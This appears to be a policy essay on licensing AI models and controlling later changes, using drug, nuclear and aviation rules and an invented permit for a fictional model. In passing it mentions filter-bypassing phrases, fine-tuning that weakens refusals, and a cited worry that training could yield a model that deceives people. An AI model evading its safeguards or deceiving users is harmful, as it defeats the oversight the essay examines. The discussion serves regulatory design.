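# Controlling changes after approval: how AI model authorization could handle new uses, transfers and growing capabilities

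## What an AI approval is and how its scope can be exceeded

An AI approval is an official decision that someone may train, release or use an AI model. A license or permit is the document that records it. Governments have long required this kind of approval for aircraft, medicines, power stations and banks. A company applies, an authority examines the application, and the activity stays illegal until the authority agrees. The authority approves one version of the model, with certain safeguards, for certain uses and users. The approval is given to a named holder and may last only for a limited time. Together, these limits make up the approved scope.

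California's rules for driverless taxis provide an example of a written scope. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists the kinds of road, the areas and the vehicle models that the company's permission covers. To serve more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and to use a new vehicle called the Ojai, Waymo needed approval from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles agreed on November 21, 2025. On January 28, 2026, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve a revised passenger safety plan for the larger area and the new vehicle. The CPUC (2026) approved the plan on August 14, six and a half months later.

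Waymo's case is easy because San Diego's boundaries are known, a new car is hard to hide, and the company disclosed its plans itself. By contrast, a general-purpose language model can be put to a new task overnight, passed to someone else as a computer file, or become better at something dangerous because a user found a better way to prompt it. The main questions are which changes should reopen an approval, who must notice them, and what happens then.

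### Approval compared with registration, disclosure and liability

Governments have milder tools than approval, and people often run them together.

Registration gives a government a record of who has what. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 people from AI companies, universities and research institutes, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point to the US Federal Select Agent Program. Most people who possess, use or transfer certain highly dangerous biological agents and toxins must register with the government, which keeps a database of them. (The program also includes handling rules, security checks and inspections, so it is registration with a good deal added.)

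California's SB 53 is a disclosure law for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce severe risks, but no official has to approve it before they release a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that developers need not hire an outside auditor, though they must disclose whether they used one.

Liability comes even later, because a company acts first and pays if harm follows. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a current proposal, a part of the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

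The differences matter most once something changes. A registered owner who sells can correct the entry, and a developer who alters a model can revise the published framework. Liability needs no updating, because a court looks at what happened. An approval is more easily undermined by change, because an official examined and accepted a particular thing, and that judgment may not hold if the thing is now different.

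The scope of an approval depends largely on what the official was judging. Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either an activity or the entity that carries it out. A company's license gives no assurance about the model it will build next year, and a license to release one model gives no assurance about whoever later acquires it.

### Weights, safeguards and the people who handle a model

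A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model and alter it. The usual way to alter it is fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights through further training on a smaller set of examples so that the model does better at a chosen task.

Safeguards are measures that refuse, filter or restrict dangerous requests. Developers train some into the model and place others around it, such as a filter that screens each request. Developers can quickly tighten or loosen that filter without changing the model's weights. An approval that identifies a model only by its weights therefore omits some of the safeguards that made the model acceptable.

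The developer is the company that builds the model. A deployer is a person or organization that uses a model someone else built, often inside its own product. For example, a hospital that adds a language model to its records system is a deployer.

Deployers can access a model through the developer's servers or through an open release. With server access, the weights stay with the developer and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or fix a fault for everyone at once. With an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can then study and adapt the model freely, but they can also remove its safeguards more easily, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nobody can recall the weights once they are out. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026)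 notes that an update to an open model works only for downstream developers who choose to adopt it.

A model can also change when customers access it only through the company's servers, because AI companies often let customers fine-tune it there. A deployer can then end up with a model noticeably different from the one the developer tested.

### Scope drift and regulator shopping

Scope drift is any departure from the approved scope after approval, intended or not. It can be a new use, a new holder or greater capability. None of the models in the following examples had an official approval, but the examples show how fast a description of a model can go out of date.

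Anderljung and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that was put to a new use. Researchers asked this narrow system to find the most toxic molecules it could, and it produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be at least as deadly. An approval for drug discovery would plainly not have covered this use. Most cases are less clear. The same copywriting ability can produce a company's internal newsletter or propaganda, and a developer testing the model beforehand cannot know which it will be used for.

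A model can spread to new holders just as suddenly. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and let researchers apply for access to the weights. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. If a regulator had approved LLaMA for vetted researchers, it would no longer have known who had the weights.

Greater capability is harder to spot because a model can gain it without any change to its weights. A language model performs much better with a calculator, a search engine and a few worked examples than it does unaided. Even telling it to reason step by step improves its answers to hard problems. Users, rather than developers, have found many of these techniques, some long after release.

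Safeguards can also weaken by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. For a regulator, this is much like a gain in capability, even though the model is no more capable than before, because users can now get dangerous help that they could not get when the model was tested.

Regulator shopping means choosing or switching the authority, jurisdiction or evaluator to get more lenient treatment, so it affects who judges every kind of drift. A recent American arrangement leaves room for it. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised the White House that each will hire an external safety auditor by December 31, 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the pledges are voluntary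 and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Nothing in the published commitments would stop a company from choosing an undemanding auditor, though there is no evidence that any of the six has done so.

### From the 2023 licensing proposals to December 2026

Licensing had support inside the AI industry in 2023, when OpenAI publicly argued for licenses for the most powerful models. Anderljung and colleagues set out the case for licensing the same year. They argued that dangerous capabilities can emerge without warning, even after release, that developers cannot reliably stop people from getting around a model's safeguards, and that models spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. A regulator that can only punish violations afterwards is badly placed to deal with these problems.

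They therefore considered a license for wide deployment, which a developer could obtain and keep only by demonstrating that it met set safety standards. Keeping the license would depend on the model's current state, so their proposed standards included monitoring after release. If significant new information about a model's capabilities emerged, the developer should repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards.

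They also saw a case for licensing development itself, since thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally first. They suggested using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough initial way to identify the models concerned. They cited an estimate that set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer), which was perhaps more than anyone had used to train a model at the time.

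The white paper considers licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, and warns that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It also warns that early rules could reflect a poor understanding of the technology and become hard to change, hold back safety research and strengthen the companies already in the lead. A regulator without enough expertise of its own might also come under the industry's influence.

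American legislators mostly chose disclosure instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which is built around published safety frameworks. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which takes the same approach, in December 2025. The Trump administration opposed even these state laws, arguing that they would slow innovation.

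The administration's view shifted in April 2026, when the developer Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials began to speak of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, was much weaker. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly states that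 it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified some likely gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. One can add a gap in timing, because the order's provisions on frontier models concern the period before general release and contain nothing about a model that later gains new tools, changes hands or loses a safeguard.

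The United States has no statute for licensing AI models, but several commentators think it now licenses them in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most powerful models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. By the end of the month Lee (2026) described the model as waiting for government approval in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, and on July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that together they amount to one, without explicit authority from Congress.

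*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. The White House rejects that description, and an official told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for releases by private companies.

Conner works for a progressive think tank with little sympathy for this administration, but other sources support Conner's claim. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought it risky to bypass the voluntary review. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act, one of three frontier AI bills pending in early December 2026, would in effect formalize current practice by requiring approval before release.

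"De facto licensing" seems a fair name for what a few developers face, but it does not fit the whole industry. Ramkumar found that the framework officials completed in August applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts open-weight models from American companies. That exemption is strange for anyone concerned with later changes, because nobody can recall open weights once a developer has released them.

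The administration had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. Waymo's permission comes with a map, but the public has no document showing whether the approval for GPT-5.6 was limited to a particular version, set of safeguards or group of users, and so cannot check whether OpenAI has since exceeded that scope.

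## Writing the scope of an approval

To show that a company has exceeded an approval, a regulator needs a record of what the approval allowed. Suppose an official approves "the assistant, with suitable protections". The company can later add tools, loosen a filter or open the service to new customers, and nobody can prove that it exceeded the approval, because the official never specified which tools, filters or customers were covered. Change control, meaning the rules on which later changes are forbidden or need review, notice or only a record, cannot work unless the original approval is specific.

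Aviation regulators write many of their requirements in numbers. For example, a twin-engine airliner, once 400 feet above the takeoff surface, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent, which an inspector can test. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites this rule in proposing to license frontier models the way the United States certifies aircraft. It calls for AI requirements that experiments can confirm and that together cover the risks, though it warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety if they miss something important. The approved developer would receive a "model deployment card" listing the conditions for deployment, and any other deployment would be illegal. That default matters because no card can mention everything, so the regulator has to decide in advance how to treat whatever the card leaves out.

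### What an approval can attach to

An official can approve a use, a model, a complete system or a developer.

Approval by use ties the permission to a purpose, such as summarizing hospital records. A hospital that starts using the summaries to decide who gets treated first has clearly exceeded that approval. But the hospital's supplier could swap in a stronger model or remove a filter without changing the purpose. Some dangers are also outside the user's control. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that users will generally have little ability to detect that training has produced a model that deceives people.

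People disagree about what a model is, which makes approval by model less solid than it sounds. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent definition of "AI model" or "AI system". They propose that a model consists of its trained weights and its architecture (the design of the network), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under that definition, a regulator can detect retraining and fine-tuning by comparing weights.

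If an approval covered only a model's weights, the regulator would miss nearly every other change. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their September successors calls them "two configurations" of one model. A weights-only approval would cover the public and restricted versions equally. The regulator would also miss gains from extra computing time. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do better on many tasks when given more time to work on an answer.

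With approval by system, the official approves the weights together with the filters, tools, instructions and settings around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "configuration drift" for changes to these surrounding parts that make an earlier audit out of date. A company might enable a new tool, relax a filter, or send some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. A system-level approval covers all of these changes, but it sets off frequent alarms because companies change such settings constantly.

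A regulator can examine one system thoroughly and miss a worse one at the same company. Brundage and colleagues describe auditors who find a company's flagship product well controlled but overlook a version built for one customer, or an internal tool with broader permissions. Repairs to a system can also leave a fault in the model. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training, and OpenAI regained permission by adding disclosures. But Sun and colleagues observe that the data may already have become part of the model.

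Approval of the developer covers the whole company, including unreleased models, the security of stored weights and how managers make safety decisions. But the developer's license does not bind others who download its open weights, or limit what a hospital does with a model it rents.

### The case for regulating the developer

In the fullest defense of the developer-based approach, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large AI companies rather than to models with certain properties or to particular uses. Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy shortly afterward.

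Part of their case is that developers often make new products by fine-tuning models they already have, combining them or adding software to them. If every small adjustment counts as a new model, the rules become unworkable, but a looser test may miss the changes that matter. They would instead have the company report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or something else.

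They also argue that much of the danger does not come from any single model. A company might have a highly capable autonomous agent with no knowledge of secret research on biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. An official who examined them separately might accept both, but the company could then connect them. A thief might also steal a training method rather than a model, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep the company's models safe.

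Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs, because the company keeps running and changing the product after customers have it. A manufacturer rarely does anything after a drug ships that makes it more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe financial product risky.

One proposal would cover companies that spent at least $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to in the current one. Spending is easier to track than the computing power used in training, because a regulator measuring computing power must decide whether to count what was used to produce artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers had to restart. Computing thresholds can also miss strong models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly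 fell below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in California's vetoed SB 1047.

Brundage and colleagues also conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many co-authors, so its support is not fully independent.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) disagrees, warning that rules based on general properties of companies could miss small firms with influential models, such as China's DeepSeek, while catching huge firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. Even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small if a regulator counts employees. This is a good argument against using headcount but a weaker one against a threshold that counts only AI spending, although a spending threshold would still miss a firm that built a dangerous model cheaply.

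A company could also try to escape the rules by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that banking and labor law already have tests for treating connected companies as one, and that such a maneuver would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier.

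The Center for Data Innovation prefers to keep a model-based definition and update it as the technology improves, as European law already allows. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated this approach. Whoever updates the threshold must still decide what to count, and training compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability as companies find other ways to improve their models.

*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Truth on the Market, 2026) raises a different complaint, in response to a later post by Ball rather than the Carnegie paper. It argues that AI has several layers, that rules work differently at each, and that almost any risk can justify sweeping oversight once people merge the layers. A license covering everything a company does would be open to that criticism.

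Ball and Ramakrishnan make the stronger case about whom to supervise. But they leave open what the law should then require, which could be anything from disclosure to supervision as close as that of nuclear plants. Under their proposal, no legal requirement would depend on where one model ends and another begins, which they count as an advantage. An approval does depend on that boundary, because an official examined a particular model. A permit to "release AI systems" would cover any system the company later released, including ones no official had examined.

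Regulators can regulate at more than one level. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that many industries already face rules at several stages of a product's life. For AI, the company could have standing duties on security and disclosure, and each release could have its own approval that describes a complete system.

### Whether a general-purpose model can have declared uses

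People use the same language model to fix software, plan holidays and draft contracts, so listing its uses may seem pointless. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how badly rules based on use can work. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a small business might have had to write both just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

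*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites Anthropic data showing that people use Claude mostly for software development and technical writing. A developer could therefore describe a model's main uses honestly. But the dangerous requests may be among the rare ones, and a list of common uses does not limit those requests.

A list of permitted uses works well for a narrow product. Drug labels name the conditions a medicine treats, and the EU's AI Act relies on a provider's stated "intended purpose" for many systems. For a general-purpose model, the list would have to be endless or include an entry as broad as "help with lawful tasks", which excludes almost nothing that a regulator could recognize in time to act.

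A list of prohibited uses is shorter than a list of permitted ones and leaves room for good ideas that nobody foresaw. However, code that breaks into a computer is the same whether or not the owner hired someone to test it. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse therefore depends on intent and authorization, and a company usually cannot establish either from the request alone.

The remaining option is to approve by level of risk and access, so that people must pass stronger checks to get more dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program had three levels. The general public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with safeguards better suited to work such as analyzing malware. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, required stronger verification and was for specialized work such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a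 software flaw). Approved customers had to use a workspace reserved for internal security work and could not resell their access or extend it to their own customers.

A company wrote these rules, not a government, but they show that it is possible to write a usable scope for a general-purpose model. A regulator would still face a hard choice about how many people to admit. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic was giving only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview while OpenAI was trying to reach many more defenders. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that existing safety frameworks cover what developers should do as capabilities grow but include little on who may obtain those capabilities.

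Verifying who a customer is doesn't rule out later misuse, and the developer can enforce access levels only while it controls the weights. For a hosted general-purpose model, access levels still seem the best basis for a scope, with a short list of prohibited uses added. Lists of permitted uses make more sense for deployers, whose products usually have a narrower purpose.

### An invented permit

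The permit below is for a fictional company, Larkfield AI, and its fictional model, Tern 2. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats training a model, releasing its weights and offering access through the developer's servers as separate activities to approve. This permit covers only access through Larkfield's servers, starting on January 1, 2027.

| Field | Wording |
|---|---|
| Version identifier | Tern 2, with the weights whose digital fingerprint appears in Annex A. |
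| Safeguards | Biology filter 4.1 and cyber filter 4.1, at the settings in Annex B, screen every request and answer. Each must block at least 97 percent of the dangerous requests in the regulator's private test for its subject. For level 2 users, the cyber filter is off. |
| Tools | Web search and a code-running environment with no internet connection. No other tools. At most 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning per request. |
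| Users | Level 1: any adult with an account. Level 2: up to 50 organizations that Larkfield has verified and named to the regulator, for their own staff only. |
| Uses | Level 1: any lawful use except those prohibited in Annex C. Level 2: also security testing of computer systems that the organization owns or has written permission to test. |
| Holder | Larkfield AI, Inc. No other person or company may rely on this permit. |
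| Place of hosting | Larkfield's data centers in Ohio and Oregon. No copy of the weights may leave them. |
| Expiry | December 31, 2027. |

The digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code, so an inspector who doesn't understand how the weights work can still tell whether Larkfield is running the approved ones. The approval limits reasoning because more computing time can make the same weights more capable.

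Something the permit doesn't mention may be prohibited in one field and allowed in another. Larkfield may not add a tool that the permit doesn't list, but its ordinary customers may find new lawful uses without asking permission. A regulator that banned every unlisted use would again need an endless list of permitted ones.

Suppose the safeguards field had instead read, "The holder shall maintain appropriate safeguards against misuse." In June 2027, customers complain that the cyber filter blocks harmless work, and Larkfield relaxes it. Anthropic described a similar problem when it launched Fable 5, saying that its cautious safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and that it was working to reduce these false alarms. An inspector who objected to Larkfield's change would have to argue that the new setting was not "appropriate", and Larkfield could answer that it was.

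The wording in the table solves this problem by specifying both the filter's version and settings and the result it must achieve. The inspector can compare the running filter with the permit and then repeat the test. With only a version number, the inspector could tell that Larkfield had changed the filter, but not whether the protection had become weaker. A test score alone would not be enough either, because a filter could do well on the test and still fail against a new kind of attack. The regulator keeps the test private so that Larkfield cannot adjust the filter to suit the questions.

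If Larkfield installs filter 4.2 and it blocks 98 percent of the dangerous requests, the inspector can prove that the company has departed from the permit, even though the protection may have improved. The rules on change control determine whether Larkfield needed permission first.

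## Deciding which later changes need new review

Requiring Larkfield AI to get permission before installing its improved filter would delay better protection for its customers, but if it never needed permission, it could also install a worse filter. Regulators of drugs, reactors and medical devices handle this problem by sorting changes according to how much harm they could do.

Regulators' systems differ in detail, but together they handle changes in four ways. The company needs approval before it makes the most serious changes. For less serious ones, it notifies the regulator and waits for a set period, during which the regulator can object. It can make smaller changes at once and report them later. The smallest changes need only an internal record, which an inspector can ask to see.

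### How the FDA sorts changes to approved drugs

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it also approves how the company makes, packages and labels it. The manufacturer must then tell the FDA about each change to those conditions, except for variations the approval already allows. This rule is section 314.70 of the drug regulations, titled *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. (An NDA is a new drug application.) Much of the rule dates from the FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004), which carried out a 1997 act of Congress.

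The level of review depends on the change's potential to harm the drug's quality, strength or purity. A new sterilization method has "substantial" potential, so the company needs FDA approval before it distributes drugs made that way. A new container that does not affect the drug's quality can count as a "moderate" change. The company sends the FDA a full description with its test data, and may begin distribution 30 days after the agency receives them. Removing an ingredient that only adds color is a "minimal" change, which the company describes in its next annual report.

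The company picks the level, but the FDA can overrule it. During the 30 days, the agency can reply that the change needs approval or that information is missing, and the company must then hold the product back.

The FDA also has a fast route for changes that make a drug safer. A manufacturer that learns of a new danger can usually strengthen the label's warnings as soon as the agency receives its notice, and the agency reviews the new wording afterwards. Without this route, patients would have only the old warning until the review was finished.

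The drug rule has no level for changes that need only a record. Even a new code stamped on a pill goes into the annual report. Under medical device rules, by contrast, a manufacturer can often make an insignificant change by documenting it in its own files.

The table applies the four outcomes to Larkfield's Tern 2.

| Outcome | Example from drugs or devices | Possible example for Tern 2 |
|---|---|---|
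| Prior approval | A new sterilization method for a drug | Connecting the code-running environment to the internet |
| Notice and a 30-day wait | A new drug container that does not affect quality | Replacing the web search tool with another supplier's |
| Later report | Removing an ingredient that only adds color | New server software that leaves the model's answers unchanged in tests |
| Internal record | An insignificant change to a medical device | Correcting a spelling mistake on the sign-in page |

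Larkfield's improved filter, version 4.2, would qualify for the fast route for safety improvements. Larkfield would send its results to the regulator and turn on the filter the same day. The regulator would repeat its private test and could order the company to go back to filter 4.1.

Some changes are too large for any of these levels. If a company's drug was approved based partly on other people's studies, the FDA does not accept a new active ingredient as a change to that approval, so the company has to apply again. Larkfield should likewise have to apply again if it trains a new model from scratch, even if it keeps the name Tern 2.

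Words such as "substantial" and "moderate" are open to argument. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, has its own definition of "substantial modification". The drug rule is workable partly because it gives long lists of examples, and chemists have a fair idea of what a new container or solvent will do. AI developers know much less about the effects of their own changes. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a change that looks trivial may belong at the top level. For AI, the regulator should sort changes by their tested effects wherever it can, and use the type of change only as a first guess.

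### Letting the license holder judge: nuclear plants

Operators of US nuclear plants apply a more precise test themselves. An operator's license rests on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents its engineers have analyzed. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, section 50.59 of the nuclear regulations in the eCFR, allows the operator to depart from that description without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change does not alter the technical specifications in the license or meet any of eight criteria.

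Four of the criteria concern a "more than minimal increase" in risk. The operator must ask first if a change would cause such an increase in:

- the frequency of an accident that the report already covers,
- the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction,
- the consequences of such an accident, or
- the consequences of such a malfunction.

The operator must also consider whether the change could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result not covered in the report. The seventh criterion covers changes that exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material. The eighth generally requires the operator to get permission before departing from the report's calculation methods, though it may adjust a method if the results are more cautious or essentially the same.

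That last criterion stops an operator from making a change look safe by switching to a more favorable calculation method. NRC staff explained in 1997 that a comparison is valid only if engineers use the same method to analyze the plant before and after the change. Similarly, if an AI developer changed the model and the safety test together, nobody could tell which of them had changed the score.

The operator has to write down why each change did not need permission. It sends the NRC a brief description of its changes, with a summary of each evaluation, at least every 24 months. It keeps records of plant changes until the license ends and records of procedure changes for five years. NRC inspectors can then check the reasoning, and the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) gives them guidance on which changes require a written evaluation and which require prior approval.

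This saves the NRC a lot of work, but an inspector may learn of a bad decision long after the operator has acted on it. A 24-month reporting interval would be too long for Tern 2, whose permit lasts one year. An AI company would need to report monthly or even weekly.

Operators also disagree about what "minimal" means. The NRC wrote the current criteria in 1999 because operators had applied the earlier ones inconsistently. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators use numbers instead. An operator could show that a change barely raised the calculated frequency of core damage or of a large early release of radioactivity, while preserving safety margins and backup protections. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported the package containing this proposal in July. The proposal was apparently not yet final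 in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the same executive order.

AI developers have no accepted way to calculate how often a model will help someone cause a disaster, so "more than minimal" would be even harder to apply to AI. The criterion about new types of accident would work better. Suppose Larkfield lets Tern 2 send emails as well as draft them. The company might reasonably dispute whether the old risks had grown, but it could hardly deny that sending emails lets the model fail in new ways.

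### An outdated safety assessment: the Boeing 737 MAX

Letting a company judge its own changes is dangerous if the regulator keeps relying on an old description. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and in some maneuvers they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail.

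The version of MCAS that Boeing first assessed for safety could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. These figures come from the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee on the first of two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that together killed 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

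The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft's safety told the inspector general that they did not.

Boeing made the change about a year before the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, so this was not strictly scope drift, but the weakness would be the same after approval. Someone at the FAA knew about the change, but the people whose judgment depended on the old figure were never told. A notice about an AI model should therefore go to the officials who assessed the model, and they should have to confirm or revise their assessment.

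A written limit would also have helped. If an aircraft's approval states that its software may move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees, a change to 2.5 degrees clearly needs a new review, even if the engineers think it is routine. The equivalent for an AI agent is a list of what it may do without a person's agreement, such as spending money or deleting files.

### The cost of reviewing too much

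If a regulator responded to a disaster like this by requiring approval for every change, it would either fall far behind or start approving changes without reading them properly. In an invented example, a regulator supervises 20 AI developers that each make three changes a week, or 3,120 changes a year in total. If each review took one official five working days, the regulator would need about 71 officials who did nothing else. If only one change in 20 needed approval, four officials could do the work.

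Slow reviews can also delay fixes for known security flaws. When someone discovers a phrase that gets past Tern 2's cyber filter, Larkfield should be able to block it within hours. Even a 30-day wait would give attackers a month to use it, and Waymo waited more than six months for approval of its revised safety plan. The FDA's prior-approval route partly addresses this problem by letting a drug company ask for a faster review for public health reasons or in cases of extraordinary hardship, but the company must still wait for that review.

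The fast route for safety improvements handles most security fixes to filters. Fixes to the weights are harder because retraining a model to refuse one kind of request can change its behavior elsewhere. A sensible rule would let the company release an urgent fix immediately, provided it tells the regulator within a day, completes the full tests within a few weeks and keeps the previous version ready in case the fix makes something else worse.

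Too much review can make safety analysis worse. The NRC argues that requiring operators to seek license amendments before they use newer, more accurate ways of modeling their reactors takes up time on both sides and discourages operators from adopting better tools. It proposes to approve an operator's process for checking such models instead of each new model. The NRC isn't neutral, because the president has ordered it to speed up licensing, but its argument is plausible. It also applies to AI companies that want to replace an old safety test with a better one. They could run both tests for a while so that the regulator can compare the scores.

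### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can avoid many separate reviews by approving a series of changes in advance. The drug rule allows a limited version of this. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a protocol that lays out the tests for a particular type of manufacturing change, and the FDA may then accept a lower level of reporting for changes of that type.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, which suits hardware better than software that its maker keeps retraining. In December 2022 Congress authorized what the FDA calls predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). A company that follows an approved plan can make significant changes without a new submission for each one.

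The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of a plan, which the agency kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. The first part lists the specific changes, how well the device should perform after each, and how often updates will come. It also states whether software will make the changes automatically and whether every device will get the same ones. The second part is a protocol for making the changes, which covers the data, retraining, tests with pass marks fixed in advance, and how updates will reach users. In the third, the company assesses the changes' benefits and risks and explains how its tests will keep the device safe.

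A plan may not take the device outside its intended use. It generally should not change the disease or patients the device is for either, because the FDA would struggle to judge in advance whether the device would still be safe and effective. But a company can plan to retrain the device for a particular group within the patients it already covers. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Changes to the plan itself will generally need a new review.

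The FDA can also enforce the plan. A company that departs from it would generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can seek to seize the product or get a court order against the company. A company that decides not to make a planned change does not violate the plan.

Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. Its makers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training, and checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

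Few companies have used these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, of which 28 (16.7 percent) had a plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* describes a study covering 2023 to 2025 by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who also found that most manufacturers were not using plans and called this a "missed opportunity".

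These figures do not show whether the plans work. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so nearly all the devices in the first count came too early to benefit from it. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their devices much, and others may find it easier to file a new submission for each change than to predict their changes years ahead.

The main difficulty with a general-purpose model is predicting what a change will do. Larkfield could write a good plan for retraining its filters every month, with a pass mark of 97 percent and a limit on how many harmless requests they may block, but not for "improved reasoning", because it would not know what the improved model could do until it had trained it. The FDA is still working out how to handle devices built on generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess their risks,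 evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### How small changes add up

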